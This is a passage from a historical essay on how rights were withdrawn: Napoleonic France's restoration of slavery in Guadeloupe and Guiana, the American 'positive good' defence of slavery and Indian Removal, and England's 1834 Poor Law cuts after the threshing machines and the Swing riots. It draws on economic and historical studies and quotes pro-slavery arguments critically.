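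Niort and Richard think Bonaparte kept the order secret partly because he feared an uprising and partly because he knew it was illegal. The constitution required a law for the colonies, and an ordinary statute could not give him the power to legislate alone. Lacrosse, who took command again after Richepance died in September, had only 450 fit soldiers left from the expedition and did not dare publish the order. Meanwhile, the administration itself sold at least 1,323 people in 1802 and 1803, mostly Africans whom Guadeloupe's privateers had taken from captured slave ships. A new governor published the order in May 1803.

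A consular order of 7 December 1802 tied freed people in Guiana to plantations and workshops, again without mentioning slavery. The official in charge there was Victor Hugues, who had armed former slaves in the 1790s to defend Guadeloupe against the British.

### "Maintained" or "restored"

Girard objects to the usual description of the law of 20 May 1802 as the one that restored slavery, because it kept slavery where it already existed and left the decree of 1794 in force everywhere else. He is right about the wording. But the Convention had abolished slavery in every colony, so an enslaved worker in Réunion had a legal claim to freedom that his master was ignoring, and the law of 1802 took that claim away. Fondation Napoléon adds that Bonaparte instructed his captains-general to restore slavery everywhere once they judged the moment right.

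| Colony | 1794 to 1802 | 1802 to 1803 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Martinique, Saint Lucia, Tobago | Slavery continues under British occupation | The law of 20 May keeps it |
| Réunion, Île de France | Planters refuse to apply the decree | The law of 20 May keeps slavery and makes it legal |
| Guadeloupe | Legal freedom, with compulsory plantation work | Local orders and a secret consular order restore slavery |
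| Guiana | Legal freedom | A consular order restores slavery without naming it |
| Saint-Domingue | Legal freedom, with compulsory plantation work | War, then independence without slavery |

"Restored" clearly fits Guadeloupe and Guiana, where people had been living in freedom and lost it. In Réunion, abolition had never been put into practice, so it ended only in law. Niort and Richard argue that no valid law ever restored slavery in Guadeloupe, although slavery lasted there for another 46 years.

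### The war in Saint-Domingue

Leclerc landed in Saint-Domingue early in 1802, promising to preserve freedom, and many Black officers and cultivators believed him or were tired of Louverture. Louverture agreed to a ceasefire in May. Leclerc deported him in June, and Louverture died in a French prison the next year. Leclerc's labour code was almost a copy of Louverture's, which Leclerc admitted was so strict that he would not have dared to propose it himself.

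Whether Bonaparte already meant to restore slavery in Saint-Domingue is still disputed. His secret instructions to Leclerc referred to free cultivators. But Age of Revolutions' *Haiti and the Colonial Predicament of Language in Zamoyski’s Napoleon, A Life* (2019) argues that Louverture's constitution had itself abolished slavery, so overthrowing him put emancipation in question whatever the instructions said. Decrès wrote to Leclerc in 1802 that the time would come to return the former slaves to their "original condition", once they had felt the difference between a usurper's tyranny and good treatment by their legitimate owners. Girard also supposes that Bonaparte would have wanted to restore slavery after a decisive victory. On either account, the cultivators' freedom depended on what France could enforce.

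Yellow fever soon weakened Leclerc's army. By September he had at most 10,000 men left, 6,000 of them in hospital, and he relied on Black troops under Dessalines and other generals who had joined him on the promise of freedom. He was also trying to disarm everyone else. Sonthonax and Louverture had both told the former slaves that only their weapons guaranteed their freedom, so many took the confiscation of their guns as a sign that slavery was coming back. Richepance had shipped 1,500 captured rebels out of Guadeloupe, hoping to sell them in the Spanish colonies. When one of the ships stopped in Saint-Domingue, a few of the rebels swam ashore and told people what had happened in Guadeloupe. Leclerc wrote in September that the revolt, until then partial, had become general.

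Leclerc concluded that he would have to kill every Black adult in the mountains and half of the people in the plains. On his orders, French troops drowned whole units of their own Black soldiers, and the remaining Black generals went over to the rebels. He died of yellow fever that autumn. His successor, Rochambeau, used mass drownings, torture and dogs brought from Cuba. War with Britain resumed in May 1803, the British navy blockaded the ports, and the French surrendered in November. Dessalines declared Haiti independent on 1 January 1804.

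The freed people of Saint-Domingue still had an army when the news came, while those of Guadeloupe had just lost theirs. This wasn't the only difference, since Saint-Domingue also had about five times as many former slaves, and fever and the British navy helped defeat the French there. But French commanders acted as if the army mattered. Leclerc wrote that he could not restore slavery yet, while Richepance began to do so as soon as he had beaten Delgrès.

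After the victory, Dessalines kept the compulsory plantation system and had most of the remaining white planters killed in 1804, so that his officers would get the plantations' income. Forced work on the plantations ended only in the 1820s. In 1825 France threatened war unless Haiti compensated the former slaveholders. Haiti did not finish paying until 1947, according to DW's *Remembering that Napoleon reinstated slavery* (2021).

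### Why it happened, and what ended it

Planters had wanted slavery back since 1794 because it was profitable, so profit alone cannot explain why they got it in 1802. The military position had also changed. Abolition had secured the loyalty of Black soldiers, and it rested partly on France's need for them during the war. Peace with Britain reduced that need and let France send troops across the Atlantic to disarm them. It also revived hopes of an American empire, with Louisiana supplying the sugar islands.

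Racism shaped the result more than Goncharova allows when she calls the decision political rather than racist. The government also barred people of colour from entering mainland France without permission and banned mixed marriages, neither of which helped sugar production. The draft order for Guadeloupe cited as justification the "appalling use" that Black people there had made of their freedom by taking up arms. Niort and Richard reply that the colony had been largely calm until Richepance arrived. This fits poorly with Buchanan and Powell's idea that alarm about a dangerous group precedes the loss of rights, because much of the alarm was about resistance caused by fear of re-enslavement. There is also little sign that the French public had turned against abolition. Police reports recorded popular opposition to the expedition, and Girard notes that the fiercest pro-slavery books came out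 only after the fleet had sailed.

One-man rule made the reversal much easier. Bonaparte could purge a chamber, sign an illegal order and hide it from the legislature. Yet most of the remaining legislators voted for the law of 20 May, so he was not acting against all of France's institutions. Those institutions failed partly because they had already lost their most independent members, and partly because most of the rest did not object enough.

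Bonaparte banned the slave trade during his brief return to power in 1815, but the restored king annulled his acts. Guadeloupe had 102,989 slaves by 1810, compared with the 86,100 officials had counted in 1789. DW gives an estimate of 300,000 people condemned to slavery by the decisions of 1802. Those in Guadeloupe, Martinique, Guiana and Réunion remained enslaved until 1848, when another revolution in Paris brought in a republican government that abolished slavery for good. Even then, nobody formally repealed the Code Noir, the 1685 royal edict that treated slaves as property. The National Assembly voted to repeal it in May 2026, by 254 to 0, AP reported.

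## The American cotton boom, 1790–1860: slavery defended and Native nations expelled

Bonaparte sold Louisiana to the United States in 1803, as his army was failing in Saint-Domingue. Much of the land between Georgia and Texas suited cotton, which British mills were buying in growing quantities, and planters spread across it over the next half-century. As they spread, Southern leaders who had called slavery a necessary evil began to defend it as good, and the federal government expelled Native nations whose land it had promised never to take without their consent.

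### The necessary evil

Before the Revolution, slavery was legal throughout Britain's North American colonies and few people challenged it. By 1804 every Northern state had abolished it or passed a law to end it gradually. Leading Southerners also condemned slavery, at least in principle. The Virginia revolutionary Patrick Henry called it a "lamentable evil", according to Temperley's review of Eva Sheppard Wolf's *Race and Liberty in the New Nation*. But slaves produced most of Virginia's exports and were worth more than any other property except land, and slaveholders feared what freed slaves might do.

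Virginia did make one real concession in 1782, when a new law let owners free healthy adults by will or deed without asking the legislature, and let the people they freed stay in the state. The American Social History Project's *Virginians Petition to Prevent the Emancipation of Slaves* counts over 1,200 Virginians who petitioned for repeal. When Methodists petitioned for general emancipation, James Madison reported great indignation in the assembly and a motion to throw the petition under the table.

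Wolf estimates that owners freed about 10,000 people under this law, while *The Virginia Manumission Act, 1782*, a textbook chapter, gives a figure of about 20,000. Virginia had almost 300,000 enslaved people in 1790, so even the higher figure is under 7 per cent of that population. Wolf also sampled the papers in which owners in eight counties recorded their decisions to free people. *Gellman reviews Wolf, Race and Liberty* (Gellman 2007) reports her finding that most owners acted on principle only in the first decade. From the mid-1790s, they increasingly used the promise of freedom to get loyalty and harder work, or sold people their freedom. Some of these people spent forty years buying themselves and their families.

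The South had antislavery societies, and those in Maryland, Virginia, Delaware and Kentucky sent delegates to national conventions. They were small and careful. *Abolition Societies* describes one in Alexandria, Virginia, that had nineteen members in 1827 and worked mainly on behalf of free Black people held illegally.

Opposition to slavery was therefore never a settled norm in the South, where powerful people disputed it openly and few owners acted on it. The South did have a legal route to freedom for enslaved people, and its leaders habitually described slavery as a wrong that ought to end some day, but it gave up both.

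### Cotton and the price of people

American growers produced about 3,000 bales of cotton in 1790 and over 4 million in 1860. The cotton gin, invented in the 1790s, separated the fibre from the seed and made it profitable to grow the short-fibred cotton that did well inland. According to the introduction to Calhoun's *Speech on Abolition Petitions*, the enslaved population rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to over two million in 1830. It reached four million by 1860.

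Congress banned the import of captives from Africa in 1808, so cotton growers bought people from the older states. Owners and traders sold over a million people across state lines between the Revolution and the Civil War, and these sales probably broke up a third of first marriages among slaves in the upper South. In Georgia the price of a "prime field hand" rose from $450 in 1800 to $1,650 in 1859, even though cotton became much cheaper, as Casement notes in *Southern Slavery and Antebellum Law*. Virginia grew little cotton, but its slaveholders profited from the boom because cotton growers wanted to buy the people they owned.

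In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of labour coercion, anything that makes a worker's effort more valuable makes coercion more profitable, and Southern legislatures did make slavery harder to leave. From May 1806, anyone newly freed in Virginia had to leave the state within twelve months. Those who stayed lost the right to freedom, and the overseers of the poor could sell them for the benefit of the local poor, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *An ACT to amend the several laws concerning slaves*. *Living Free in Virginia*, from the museum at Monticello, Thomas Jefferson's estate, reports that owners then freed hardly anyone, although officials enforced the law inconsistently. Jefferson had to ask the legislature to let five men he freed in his will stay in the state.

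Louisiana's legislature went further, as 64 Parishes' *Manumission* recounts. Under Spanish rule, which ended in 1803, enslaved people there could buy their freedom even if their owners objected. From 1807 an owner needed the legislature's approval to free anyone under thirty. From 1830 the owner also had to post a $1,000 bond to guarantee that the freed person would leave the state within thirty days. A law of 1852 required freed people to leave the United States, and in 1857 the legislature banned freeing slaves altogether. Between 1856 and 1861 seven Southern states passed laws under which free Black people could "voluntarily" become slaves. Virginia's version, in Encyclopedia Virginia's *An ACT for the Voluntary Enslavement of Free Negroes*, let them apply to a court and choose their master.

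### Virginia votes on slavery

In August 1831 an enslaved preacher, Nat Turner, led a revolt in southern Virginia that killed more than fifty white people. Georgia and Louisiana responded by forbidding the import of slaves from other states, which threatened the main market for people sold from Virginia. Virginians now expected their Black population to grow faster than the white one. That December Governor John Floyd declared himself committed to ending slavery in the state, according to *The January 1832 Debate on Slavery in Virginia*.

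The House of Delegates then debated slavery for about two weeks, and its members divided largely by region. East of the Blue Ridge Mountains, Black people outnumbered whites by about three to two. In the west, most people were white small farmers, who complained that the east had more seats than its white population justified. Western critics argued mainly that slavery held back the economy, and few showed much interest in the rights of Black people. Nearly everyone on both sides wanted freed people deported, which would have been ruinously expensive. Some emancipation plans would have taken until 1910.

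On 25 January 1832, Virginia's House of Delegates rejected a motion in favour of laws for abolition by 73 votes to 58, according to the journal in the Nat Turner Project's *General Assembly Vote, January 25, 1832*. The motion would have passed if eight members had changed sides. The House then voted 65 to 58 to adopt a report proposing to remove free Black people first and to delay action on the enslaved until "a more definite development of public opinion".

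The Nat Turner Project's *General Assembly Vote, January 25, 1832 (3)* lists the votes by name and suggests that this report was not the victory for slaveholders it appears to be. Of the 58 members who had voted for abolition laws, 49 supported the report and two opposed it. The other 56 votes against it came from members who had voted against abolition laws. Slavery's firmest defenders evidently disliked the report because it treated the end of slavery as a question of timing, but they could not get a majority to reject it. So as late as 1832, the largest slave state had not committed itself to keeping slavery permanently.

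### How slavery became a "positive good"

Within months, Thomas Dew, a professor at the College of William and Mary, made the case for keeping slavery permanently. His *Review of the Debate in the Virginia Legislature* (1832) argued that people had exaggerated slavery's evils and that gradual emancipation and deportation were bound to fail. If he was right about their cost, anyone who believed both that slavery was evil and that freed people must leave the country had to give up one of those beliefs. Most white Southerners gave up the belief that slavery was evil.

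John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, made this argument in the US Senate on 6 February 1837. He said that where two such different races lived together, slavery was "instead of an evil, a good–a positive good" (reprinted in Teaching American History's *Slavery a Positive Good*). He argued that in every wealthy society one class lived on the labour of another, and that few such societies left the labourer as large a share, or looked after him as well in old age, as the South did. He contrasted the old slave among family and friends with the pauper in a European poorhouse. He also claimed that slavery made Southern politics more stable by sparing the region the conflict between labour and capital.

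Calhoun was arguing against even receiving petitions for abolition. He said that people could come to doubt even the most certain right if they treated it as open to debate. The House of Representatives had already begun in 1836 to set such petitions aside without discussion. Sauer's institutional account of moral progress relies on open argument to protect humane norms, but the defenders of slavery closed off argument as soon as they had a doctrine of their own to protect.

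*Reconstructing Racism* (Grynaviski and Munger, 2017) explains how this doctrine took hold. It argues that Southerners devised racism consciously, though perhaps not intentionally, and that racism served two purposes. It justified owning and brutalizing slaves, which protected the value of slave property, and it let owners explain to themselves and others how a good person could own slaves. An owner could regard Black people as lesser human beings who needed a father's care, or as something other than human, in which case he owed them no more than he owed his cattle. These views contradict each other, but either one relieved him of guilt. Writers also gave religious justifications, as in 1835, when the *Charleston Mercury* ran articles claiming that Christianity required race-based slavery.

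Slaveholders' financial motive for defending slavery is easy to underestimate. A slave's price depended on the labour a buyer expected to take over many years, so doubts about slavery's future lowered that price at once. Suppose an owner makes $30 a year from one person's labour and could earn 7 per cent on other investments. If slavery seems certain to last, that person sells for about $430. If buyers see a 3 per cent chance each year that the state will abolish slavery without compensation, the price falls to roughly $300. An owner who did not intend to free anyone would still lose money if his neighbours talked of slavery as a temporary evil.

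Grynaviski and Munger show more clearly why the doctrine suited slaveholders than how each of them came to believe it. Most white Southern families owned no slaves, so the property motive applies to them only indirectly, though racism gave them a standing above Black people that required nothing of them. Grynaviski and Munger conclude more broadly that societies have no reliable mechanism for correcting their moral beliefs. The persistence of this racism long after abolition supports that conclusion, because people kept the belief when there was no longer any slave property for it to protect.

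### Why the South changed its mind

Profit explains much of the regional variation in support for slavery. Slavery's defenders were strongest where there were the most slaves, and opposition came from regions that depended on it less. In Accomack County, on Virginia's Eastern Shore, an exceptional number of owners freed slaves after tobacco farming collapsed. Profit explains the timing of slavery's defense less well. Cotton had been booming for about forty years when Calhoun called slavery a positive good, and for most of that time planters had grown rich while admitting that slavery was wrong.

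Fear of revolt better fits the laws on freeing slaves. In 1800 Virginians discovered that an enslaved blacksmith named Gabriel was planning an uprising near Richmond, and they were also alarmed by news of the larger revolt in Saint-Domingue. Temperley lists both among the causes of the 1806 law. Cerato (2014) finds that alarm after the Haitian Revolution also led Georgia's authorities to ban the freeing of slaves and require free Black people to obtain white guardians. Buchanan and Powell would expect this, since a perceived threat came before the loss of a protection. But fear also worked against slavery, as Turner's revolt brought Virginia closer to abolition than any appeal to natural rights had. Nor does fear readily explain the doctrine that slaves were contented and well cared for, since a massacre by slaves would suggest the opposite.

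Calhoun himself blamed Northern abolitionists, whose movement grew very fast in the 1830s. In 1837 the American Anti-Slavery Society, founded four years earlier, listed 1,006 antislavery societies, and the 607 that reported their membership had 55,790 members (The Liberator Files, *1006 Anti-Slavery Societies nationally*). This growth helps explain why Southern politicians wanted a defence they could state in public, since calling slavery a "necessary evil" admits that it is evil and leaves only its necessity to defend. It cannot explain the restrictions of 1806 and 1807, or those in South Carolina, where the government restricted and then prohibited private manumission early in the century (Butler 2020, *Private Manumission*). Dew's pamphlet also came out before the national society existed.

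Opinion may have changed less than the founders' words suggest. Wolf thinks white Virginians' commitment to slavery was never seriously in doubt. She argues that even the ban on importing slaves served owners who wanted to keep prices up. Virginia limited citizenship to white people early on, so its declaration that all men were by nature free had little bearing on slaves. Grynaviski and Munger read the evidence differently. They note that a plan to free and deport slaves born after 1840 had broad support from Virginia's newspapers in the winter of 1831–32, and that opponents of slavery had largely disappeared from Southern politics within five years. *Can These Be The Sons of Their Fathers* (1997), a thesis on Virginia's slavery debate, likewise argues that the defence of slavery changed radically that winter.

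Both can be right, because a belief can be sincere and still have little effect on conduct. Many Southerners probably did think slavery was wrong, but they didn't expect to have to act on that belief soon. Profit kept them from acting, and it grew as slave prices rose. Turner's revolt and then the abolitionists forced them to choose between the belief and the property. That makes this a weaker example of moral backsliding than Guadeloupe, where people living in freedom lost it. Most of the enslaved in the South had no protection to lose, but they did lose a real chance that they or their children would one day be free.

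### The cost to the enslaved

Economists have long debated how profitable and productive slavery was, usually counting costs as a slaveholder would. *One Giant Leap* (Hornbeck and Logan 2023) adds the costs to enslaved people. It estimates that in 1860 an enslaver paid about $60 a year for each person's labour, half for food and other upkeep and half as the annual cost of having bought the person. Free workers take a job only if the pay covers what the work costs them, but under slavery that cost could exceed anything the enslaver paid or gained. Hornbeck and Logan estimate the cost to enslaved people in three ways.

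| What the estimate includes | Cost to each enslaved person per year | Excess over the enslaver's $60 | Total excess as a share of US output in 1860 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work in gangs, at the pay free people wanted for it | $100 | $40 | 4% |
| The same, plus control over the rest of the day and night | $180 | $120 | 12% |
| The loss of one's life to slavery, valued like a risk of death | $420 | $360 | 35% |

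After emancipation, landowners offered about two and a half times normal pay for work in closely driven gangs, and most freed people still refused. The first estimate combines that premium with the roughly $40 a year that free farm workers earned. The second adds the free wage for the hours outside work. For the third, Hornbeck and Logan use the extra pay people typically want for dangerous jobs. Someone who wants 15 per cent more pay to accept an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of dying each year values their life at 150 years' income. At $40 a year, that comes to $6,000, or $420 a year at 7 per cent interest.

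The largest figure depends on treating enslavement as equivalent to death, and nobody can measure whether it was better or worse than that. The smallest figure leaves out whippings and the sale of children. It also depends on the pay premium, and a premium of only one and a half times would make the cost $60 and remove the gap. But freed people turned down two and a half times normal pay, which is good evidence that the true cost was higher.

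Farm output in the slave states fell by about a third between 1860 and 1880, mainly because freed people chose to work less. Hornbeck and Logan calculate that emancipation was still the largest one-year economic gain in American history, because costs fell far more than output did. They add that an invention such as the cotton gin can make a society poorer, once these costs are counted, if it leads owners to use more forced labour. Slaveholders had no reason to care about any of this, because the gains from slavery went to people who could vote and use the courts, while the costs fell on people who could do neither.

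### The promise to the Native nations

In 1787 Congress passed the Northwest Ordinance, which governed the territory north of the Ohio River. It banned slavery there and promised that "the utmost good faith shall always be observed towards the Indians". The government was not to take their land without their consent, and could invade their rights only in "just and lawful wars" authorised by Congress. The ordinance did not cover the South, but treaties with Native nations there made similar promises. In the Treaty of Holston of 1791, the United States "solemnly" guaranteed the Cherokees all the land they had not ceded.

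These promises were stronger in law than anything Southern states had offered the enslaved, though the government had never kept them well. It was at war with Native nations in the Ohio country by 1790, and officials often got "consent" by bribing or threatening a few chiefs. In 1802 the government also promised Georgia to buy the Native nations' land there as soon as it could peaceably and on reasonable terms. It could keep its word to both Georgia and the Cherokees only if the Cherokees agreed to sell, and in the 1820s they refused to sell any more land.

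By 1830 the cotton belt ran from South Carolina through central Georgia and Alabama into Mississippi, according to Who Built America?'s *The Consolidation of Slavery in the South, 1790-1836*. The Creeks, Choctaws and Chickasaws still held large areas of Alabama and Mississippi, and the Cherokees held northern Georgia, where prospectors had found gold. Federal officials had long urged Native people to take up settled farming and written laws. The Cherokees had done so, and by 1828 had a constitution and a newspaper. Some also owned cotton plantations and slaves. Georgia nevertheless declared their laws void, extended its own over them and barred them from testifying against white people in court.

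President Andrew Jackson asked Congress for power to move the eastern Native nations beyond the Mississippi River. Opponents organised on a scale the country had rarely seen. The missionary leader Jeremiah Evarts published essays on the treaties, and the educator Catharine Beecher started what historians usually consider the first national petition campaign by American women. Congress received hundreds of petitions. The Senate passed the Indian Removal Act in April 1830 by 28 votes to 19, and the House passed it in May by 102 to 97.

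Most members from slave states voted for the bill, and most from free states voted against it. The Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population in allotting House seats, which gave the slave states more than twenty extra members. Without those seats, the bill would probably have failed.

The act did not mention force. It let the president exchange western land for eastern land with nations that chose to move, and it denied him authority to violate existing treaties. The wording hid what the government was about to do, as the French orders for Guadeloupe had. Jackson left the nations to choose between moving and living under state laws that gave them almost no protection.

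The Cherokees took their case to the Supreme Court and won in 1832. Georgia had sentenced the missionary Samuel Worcester to four years' hard labour for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia*, Chief Justice John Marshall held that the Cherokee nation was a distinct community in which Georgia's laws had no force. Georgia ignored the ruling, kept Worcester in prison until the following January and gave Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery. President Jackson did nothing to make the state obey. The courts, the press and the petitioners had worked much as they should on the institutional account, but the president and the state government controlled the soldiers and the land offices.

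In 1835 a small group of Cherokees without authority from their government signed a treaty giving up all the nation's eastern land. The principal chief, John Ross, sent Congress a protest with more than 15,000 names. The Senate ratified the treaty anyway, by 31 votes to 15, the minimum needed for the required two-thirds. Soldiers rounded up most of the remaining Cherokees in 1838 and sent them west. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 of some 16,000 died in the camps and on the journey, though the records are poor. The Creeks, Choctaws, Chickasaws and most of Florida's Seminoles lost their homes in the same decade.

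### Wanting labour and wanting land

Planters held people in slavery because they wanted their labour, and legislators closed off routes to freedom. Planters also wanted the Native nations' land but had little use for the people living on it, so they drove them out. By 1860 Mississippi and Alabama, where much of that land lay, grew more cotton than any other states, and most of the people who picked it were slaves whom owners had brought or bought from further east.

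White Southerners regarded both enslaved Black people and Native Americans as inferior, so racism alone doesn't explain why they kept one group and expelled the other. They kept people whose labour they could own. The treatment of free Black people supports this explanation, because they were of the same race as the people kept in slavery. The Virginia delegates who wanted to keep every slave were content to deport free Black people. Many free Black people worked for white employers, but nobody could command their labour or sell them, and slaveholders thought their presence encouraged revolt.

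The contrast between holding slaves and expelling Native nations has limits. Carolina colonists had enslaved thousands of Native people around 1700, so Native people could be forced to labour too. By 1830, however, planters had no reason to try to enslave the Cherokees because they could buy slaves who had no nation or territory nearby to escape to. Enslavement did not keep people at home or safe either. A million were sold across state lines, and the financial reason owners had to keep their slaves alive also led them to oppose every proposal to free them. The difference between the two groups matters for AI, which could leave many people in the position of those whose labour nobody needs.

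Slavery ended only when the South lost the Civil War and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished it in 1865. Nobody reversed the expulsions. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* that Congress had never dissolved the reservation it promised the Creeks in the west. Much of eastern Oklahoma is therefore still Native land for the purposes of federal criminal law, but the ruling returned none of the Creeks' former land in Alabama.

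## England, 1795–1834: the right to poor relief cut back

In August 1834 the British Parliament cut back the right to relief that the poor of England and Wales had held for more than two centuries. Parishes still had to keep their poor from starving, but the new rules made relief so unpleasant to claim that many people went without it. Farm labourers lost the most. Machines had recently taken over much of their winter work, which makes this the historical case closest to labour substitution.

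### The old Poor Law

Acts of 1597–98 and 1601 required each parish, the smallest unit of local government, to tax property and support anyone who could not support themselves. Parish overseers had to find work for the able-bodied, apprentice poor children and give money to the old and disabled. *Is There Profit in Reforming the Poor?* (Clark and Page 2000) calls this a legal right to subsistence. The economic historian George Boyer reports that every parish was probably collecting the tax by 1700. A law of 1662 allowed parishes to send away newcomers who seemed likely to need relief, so the right was secure only in a person's home parish. Otherwise the norm was about as settled as any in this period, at least until economists began to attack it in the late eighteenth century.

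At first most of the money went to widows, orphans and the old. That changed in the south and east as real wages fell. In May 1795, when bread was very expensive, magistrates at Speenhamland in Berkshire adopted a scale that guaranteed each household a minimum weekly income, based on the price of bread and the size of the family. The parish made up any shortfall, even if the head of the household had a job. Other places had similar scales, usually only in years of high prices. Many parishes also paid allowances to families with four or more young children and supported farm labourers who had no work in winter.

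Spending on poor relief rose from 1.0 per cent of national income in 1748–50 to 2.7 per cent in 1818–20, well above the level on the Continent. Boyer, in *Politics and Welfare*, attributes part of the increase to the farmers who ran the parishes. Grain farmers needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, so they laid men off in the autumn and let the parish feed them until spring. Shopkeepers and small family farmers, who hired nobody, paid part of the cost. Some of the apparent generosity to labourers was therefore a subsidy to their employers, who wanted them available the following summer.

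### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The main winter job was threshing, beating grain out of its husks with a hand-held flail. It provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought more of them after 1810, as they became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive.

In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and more than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties. Rioters burned barns and haystacks, sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing" and broke threshing machines. They also drove out overseers of the poor, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019), so they were angry about relief as well as machines. The army put the riots down, and judges passed 252 death sentences.

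In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Caprettini and Voth tested whether the machines caused the riots. They located machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from official farming surveys, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 per cent of those with one.

This comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine, and some other hardship may have led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils. Parishes with only heavy clay had about half as many machines and half as many riots as parishes with no heavy clay. Yet before 1830, clay parishes had no less unrest than others and spent about the same on poor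 relief.

The size of the effect is much less certain. In the direct comparison, each extra machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, while the method based on soil gives 6.4 to 6.6. The larger figure can't be right for a single machine, because parishes had 0.062 recorded machines on average, which would imply 0.4 riots per parish, and there were only 0.31. The figure is probably too high because most machines never appeared in a newspaper, so each recorded machine stands for several. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of these had an advertisement that mentioned one.

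Machines had only about a third as much effect on rioting in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns. Caprettini and Voth treat this result as suggestive, but it fits the idea that labourers with better alternatives had less reason to riot. The machines also replaced people for only part of the year, since farmers still needed labourers at harvest. Winter unemployment was 7.6 per cent where the machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere, while summer unemployment did not differ.

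### The riots and the Reform Act of 1832

At most 3 per cent of the English population could vote in 1830, and Manchester and Birmingham had no members of Parliament of their own. The Whigs, who took office that November, proposed to give seats to the industrial cities and votes to more property holders. Their bill passed the House of Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then had the king call an election, which became in effect a referendum on the bill, and the Whigs won clearly.

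Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, asked whether the riots had frightened voters into supporting reform. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the results of the 1831 election with earlier ones. Each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies. By this estimate, the riots raised that share from 42.9 to 48.1 per cent in the average constituency, compared with an actual share of 56.6 per cent in 1831. Aidt and Franck say the riots account for about half of the increase, but by their own figures it is closer to two-fifths.

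They also used the travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the riots began, to predict which constituencies would have riots for reasons unrelated to their politics. The effect estimated this way is larger, and big enough to explain the whole increase. Nearby riots do not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them, so it is less likely that rioting simply happened in places that already favoured the Whigs. The findings fit the theory that elites share power when they fear a revolution.

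Members of Parliament seem to have reacted differently from voters. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) studied the one-vote victory of March 1831 and found that peaceful campaigning and, to some extent, violent unrest in towns influenced how members voted, but rural unrest did not. Even after the election, the House of Lords rejected the bill in autumn 1831 and gave way only after further unrest, mostly urban, in May 1832. The Swing riots probably helped to elect the majority for reform, but the bill passed because of pressure from other people.

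The Reform Act roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4 and 6 per cent of the population. In the towns it gave the vote to householders with property worth £10 a year, and in the counties to tenants who paid £50 in rent. It therefore gave more power to people who paid local taxes, including the tax that funded poor relief, while the labourers who had rioted did not get the vote.

### The New Poor Law

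The government appointed a royal commission on the Poor Laws early in 1832. Boyer attributes this to the growth in spending, the attacks by Thomas Malthus and other economists, and the Swing riots. The economist Nassau Senior and the reformer Edwin Chadwick wrote the commission's report, which won wide support in Parliament, according to UK Parliament's *Poor Law reform*. The resulting act grouped parishes into about 600 unions, each with its own board of guardians, and created a commission in London to supervise them.

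The reformers wanted able-bodied people to get help only inside a workhouse. Their principle of "less eligibility" meant that life on relief had to be worse than the life of the poorest self-supporting labourer. Because such labourers were already close to subsistence, guardians could hardly achieve this by giving people less to eat. They relied instead on confinement, dull work and the separation of husbands, wives and children, which was one of the grievances behind the protests described in EBSCO's *New Poor Law*.

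Figures collected by Boyer show how spending changed.

| Year | Real relief spending per head (1803 = 100) | Share of national income | Share of recipients in workhouses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1803 | 100 | 2.15% | 8% |
| 1821 | 114 | 2.66% | no figure |
| 1831 | 108 | 2.00% | no figure |
| 1841 | 62 | 1.12% | 15% |
| 1861 | 60 | 0.86% | 13% |
| 1881 | 69 | 0.70% | 22% |
| 1911 | 94 | no figure | 35% |

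Real spending on poor relief per head fell by 43 per cent between 1831 and 1841. Spending was high in 1831, the year of the riots, but the fall from 1826 to 1841 was still very large, at 33 per cent.

Children died as a result of the cuts. *The New Poor Law and the health of the population*, by Green, Mesevage and colleagues, estimates that a 10 per cent cut in relief was associated with 1.5 to 2 per cent more deaths in early childhood. Given the size of the cuts, this implies 8 to 10 per cent more deaths at ages one to four, and rural life expectancy 2 to 4 per cent lower. Green and colleagues note that reducing allowances for large families would be expected to have this effect.

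### Did the new voters cut relief?

The study usually cited for the claim that the Reform Act gave power to middle-class taxpayers, who then voted to pay less, is about later spending on town services. *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise* (2008) examined spending on water, sewers and streets by about 75 town councils in 1868, 1871 and 1886. These councils were never responsible for poor relief, and the figures begin 34 years after the New Poor Law. Extending the vote reduced spending on these services where fewer than 40 per cent of men could vote in council elections, and increased it above that level. Aidt, Daunton and Dutta, who wrote the study, argue that this is because small ratepayers did not want to pay for sanitation, whereas rich townsmen often did.

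Even the result for towns is disputed. Chapman, in *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England*, studied municipal elections between 1867 and 1900 and found the opposite pattern. Spending rose when the vote spread from the rich to the middle class, but fell after more than about half of men could vote.

Andersen, Jensen and Rasmussen (2021) offer more direct support in *Suffering from Suffrage*. They argue from the histories of England, Denmark, Norway and Prussia that where public poor relief already existed, extending the vote at first reduced social spending. One way of reducing it was to make people on relief give up civil or political rights. In England, anyone who had received relief in the past year could not vote for the guardians. But because the argument is partly based on England, the English case can't independently test it.

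The order of events weakens the case that voters played a role. The government appointed the commission months before the Reform Act became law, and Aidt and Franck point out that Whigs and Tories already agreed that the Poor Law needed reform. An unreformed Parliament might well have passed a similar law.

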